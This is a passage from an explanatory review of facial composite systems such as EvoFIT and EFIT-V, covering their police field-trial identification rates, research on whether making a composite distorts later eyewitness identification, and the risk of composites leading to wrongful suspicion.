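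A later version did much better in Humberside. *Catching even more offenders with EvoFIT facial composites* reports that police used it in 35 investigations and identified 21 suspects, or 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 74%. About 29% of the identifications, or roughly six people, ended in a conviction.

Frowd and colleagues estimate that EvoFIT has led to 5,000 identifications and 1,500 convictions in over 8,500 investigations. They base these totals on the field trials. Applying Humberside's rates to 8,500 cases gives almost the same numbers, 5,100 and 1,480, while Lancashire's 20% rate would give only 1,700 identifications. The estimate therefore seems to depend heavily on 35 investigations in one police force.

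Stephan and colleagues give a range of 4% to 55% for fieldwork with EFIT-V and EvoFIT. Randomly assigning cases to different composite systems would allow a much better comparison, though it couldn't measure how many cases police would have solved without any composite.

### Whether making a face leads to later mistakes

A witness who helps to make a composite may later have to pick the offender out of a lineup. Looking at dozens of similar faces could alter the witness's memory, as Bontrager and colleagues feared, or it could strengthen the memory through practice.

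Pike and colleagues tested this with 245 people and realistic delays. Participants watched a staged theft and came back about two days later. One group made a composite with EFIT-V, another used E-FIT, and a control group only described the thief. About 20 days after that, everyone saw a lineup of nine photographs, and half of the participants saw one that included the thief.

| | EFIT-V | E-FIT | Description only |
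|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the thief when present | 73% | 65% | 61% |
| Picked an innocent person when the thief was absent | 35% | 39% | 43% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and a further analysis ruled out a medium or large effect but not a smaller one. When the thief is absent, the results, from about 40 people per group, are compatible with EFIT-V raising false identifications by up to 14 percentage points or lowering them by up to 29. Pike and colleagues caution that their participants weren't under the stress of a real crime and that police cases can involve longer delays.

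Other research has found mostly similar results. *Does constructing a facial composite affect eyewitness memory?* (Tredoux, Sporer and colleagues, 2021) combined 23 studies with 2,276 participants and found that making a composite did not significantly harm later identification. It also found weak evidence that making one reduced wrong choices when the offender was in the lineup.

One 2005 experiment found a very large effect in the opposite direction. Only 10% of people who had made a composite picked out the target, compared with 84% of those who hadn't. Most of the difference came from people declining to choose anyone, so making a composite may have made them doubt their memory instead of replacing it with a wrong face. The experiment used a feature-based system, and no other study in the analysis found a statistically significant harmful effect.

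There is less evidence on how breeding systems perform under police conditions. In the studies that measured correct identifications, the median delay between seeing the face and making the composite was eight minutes, and only eight results came from whole-face systems.

A composite can also mislead people who never saw the offender. Tredoux and colleagues describe the case of Kirk Bloodsworth, whom police arrested largely because he resembled a composite of a suspected child murderer. He spent nine years in prison before his exoneration. They also cite the Innocence Project, which works to overturn wrongful convictions. Of 367 cases, 69% involved a mistaken eyewitness, and 27% of those involved a composite sketch. These figures don't show that the composites caused the mistakes, and sketches don't come from a breeding search, but a convincing picture of the wrong face can do the same damage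 whichever method produced it.

Publishing a composite often brings in many tips and may influence other witnesses' memories (Vredeveldt and Tredoux, 2022). According to the 2015 analysis, a wrong name is less harmful than no name, because police can check the person and rule them out. Whether this is true depends on how carefully they check. In the Derbyshire trial, someone suggested a name in 44% of cases, more than twice the share that led to an arrest. A full test of a composite system would follow up every suggested name and count how many innocent people became suspects.
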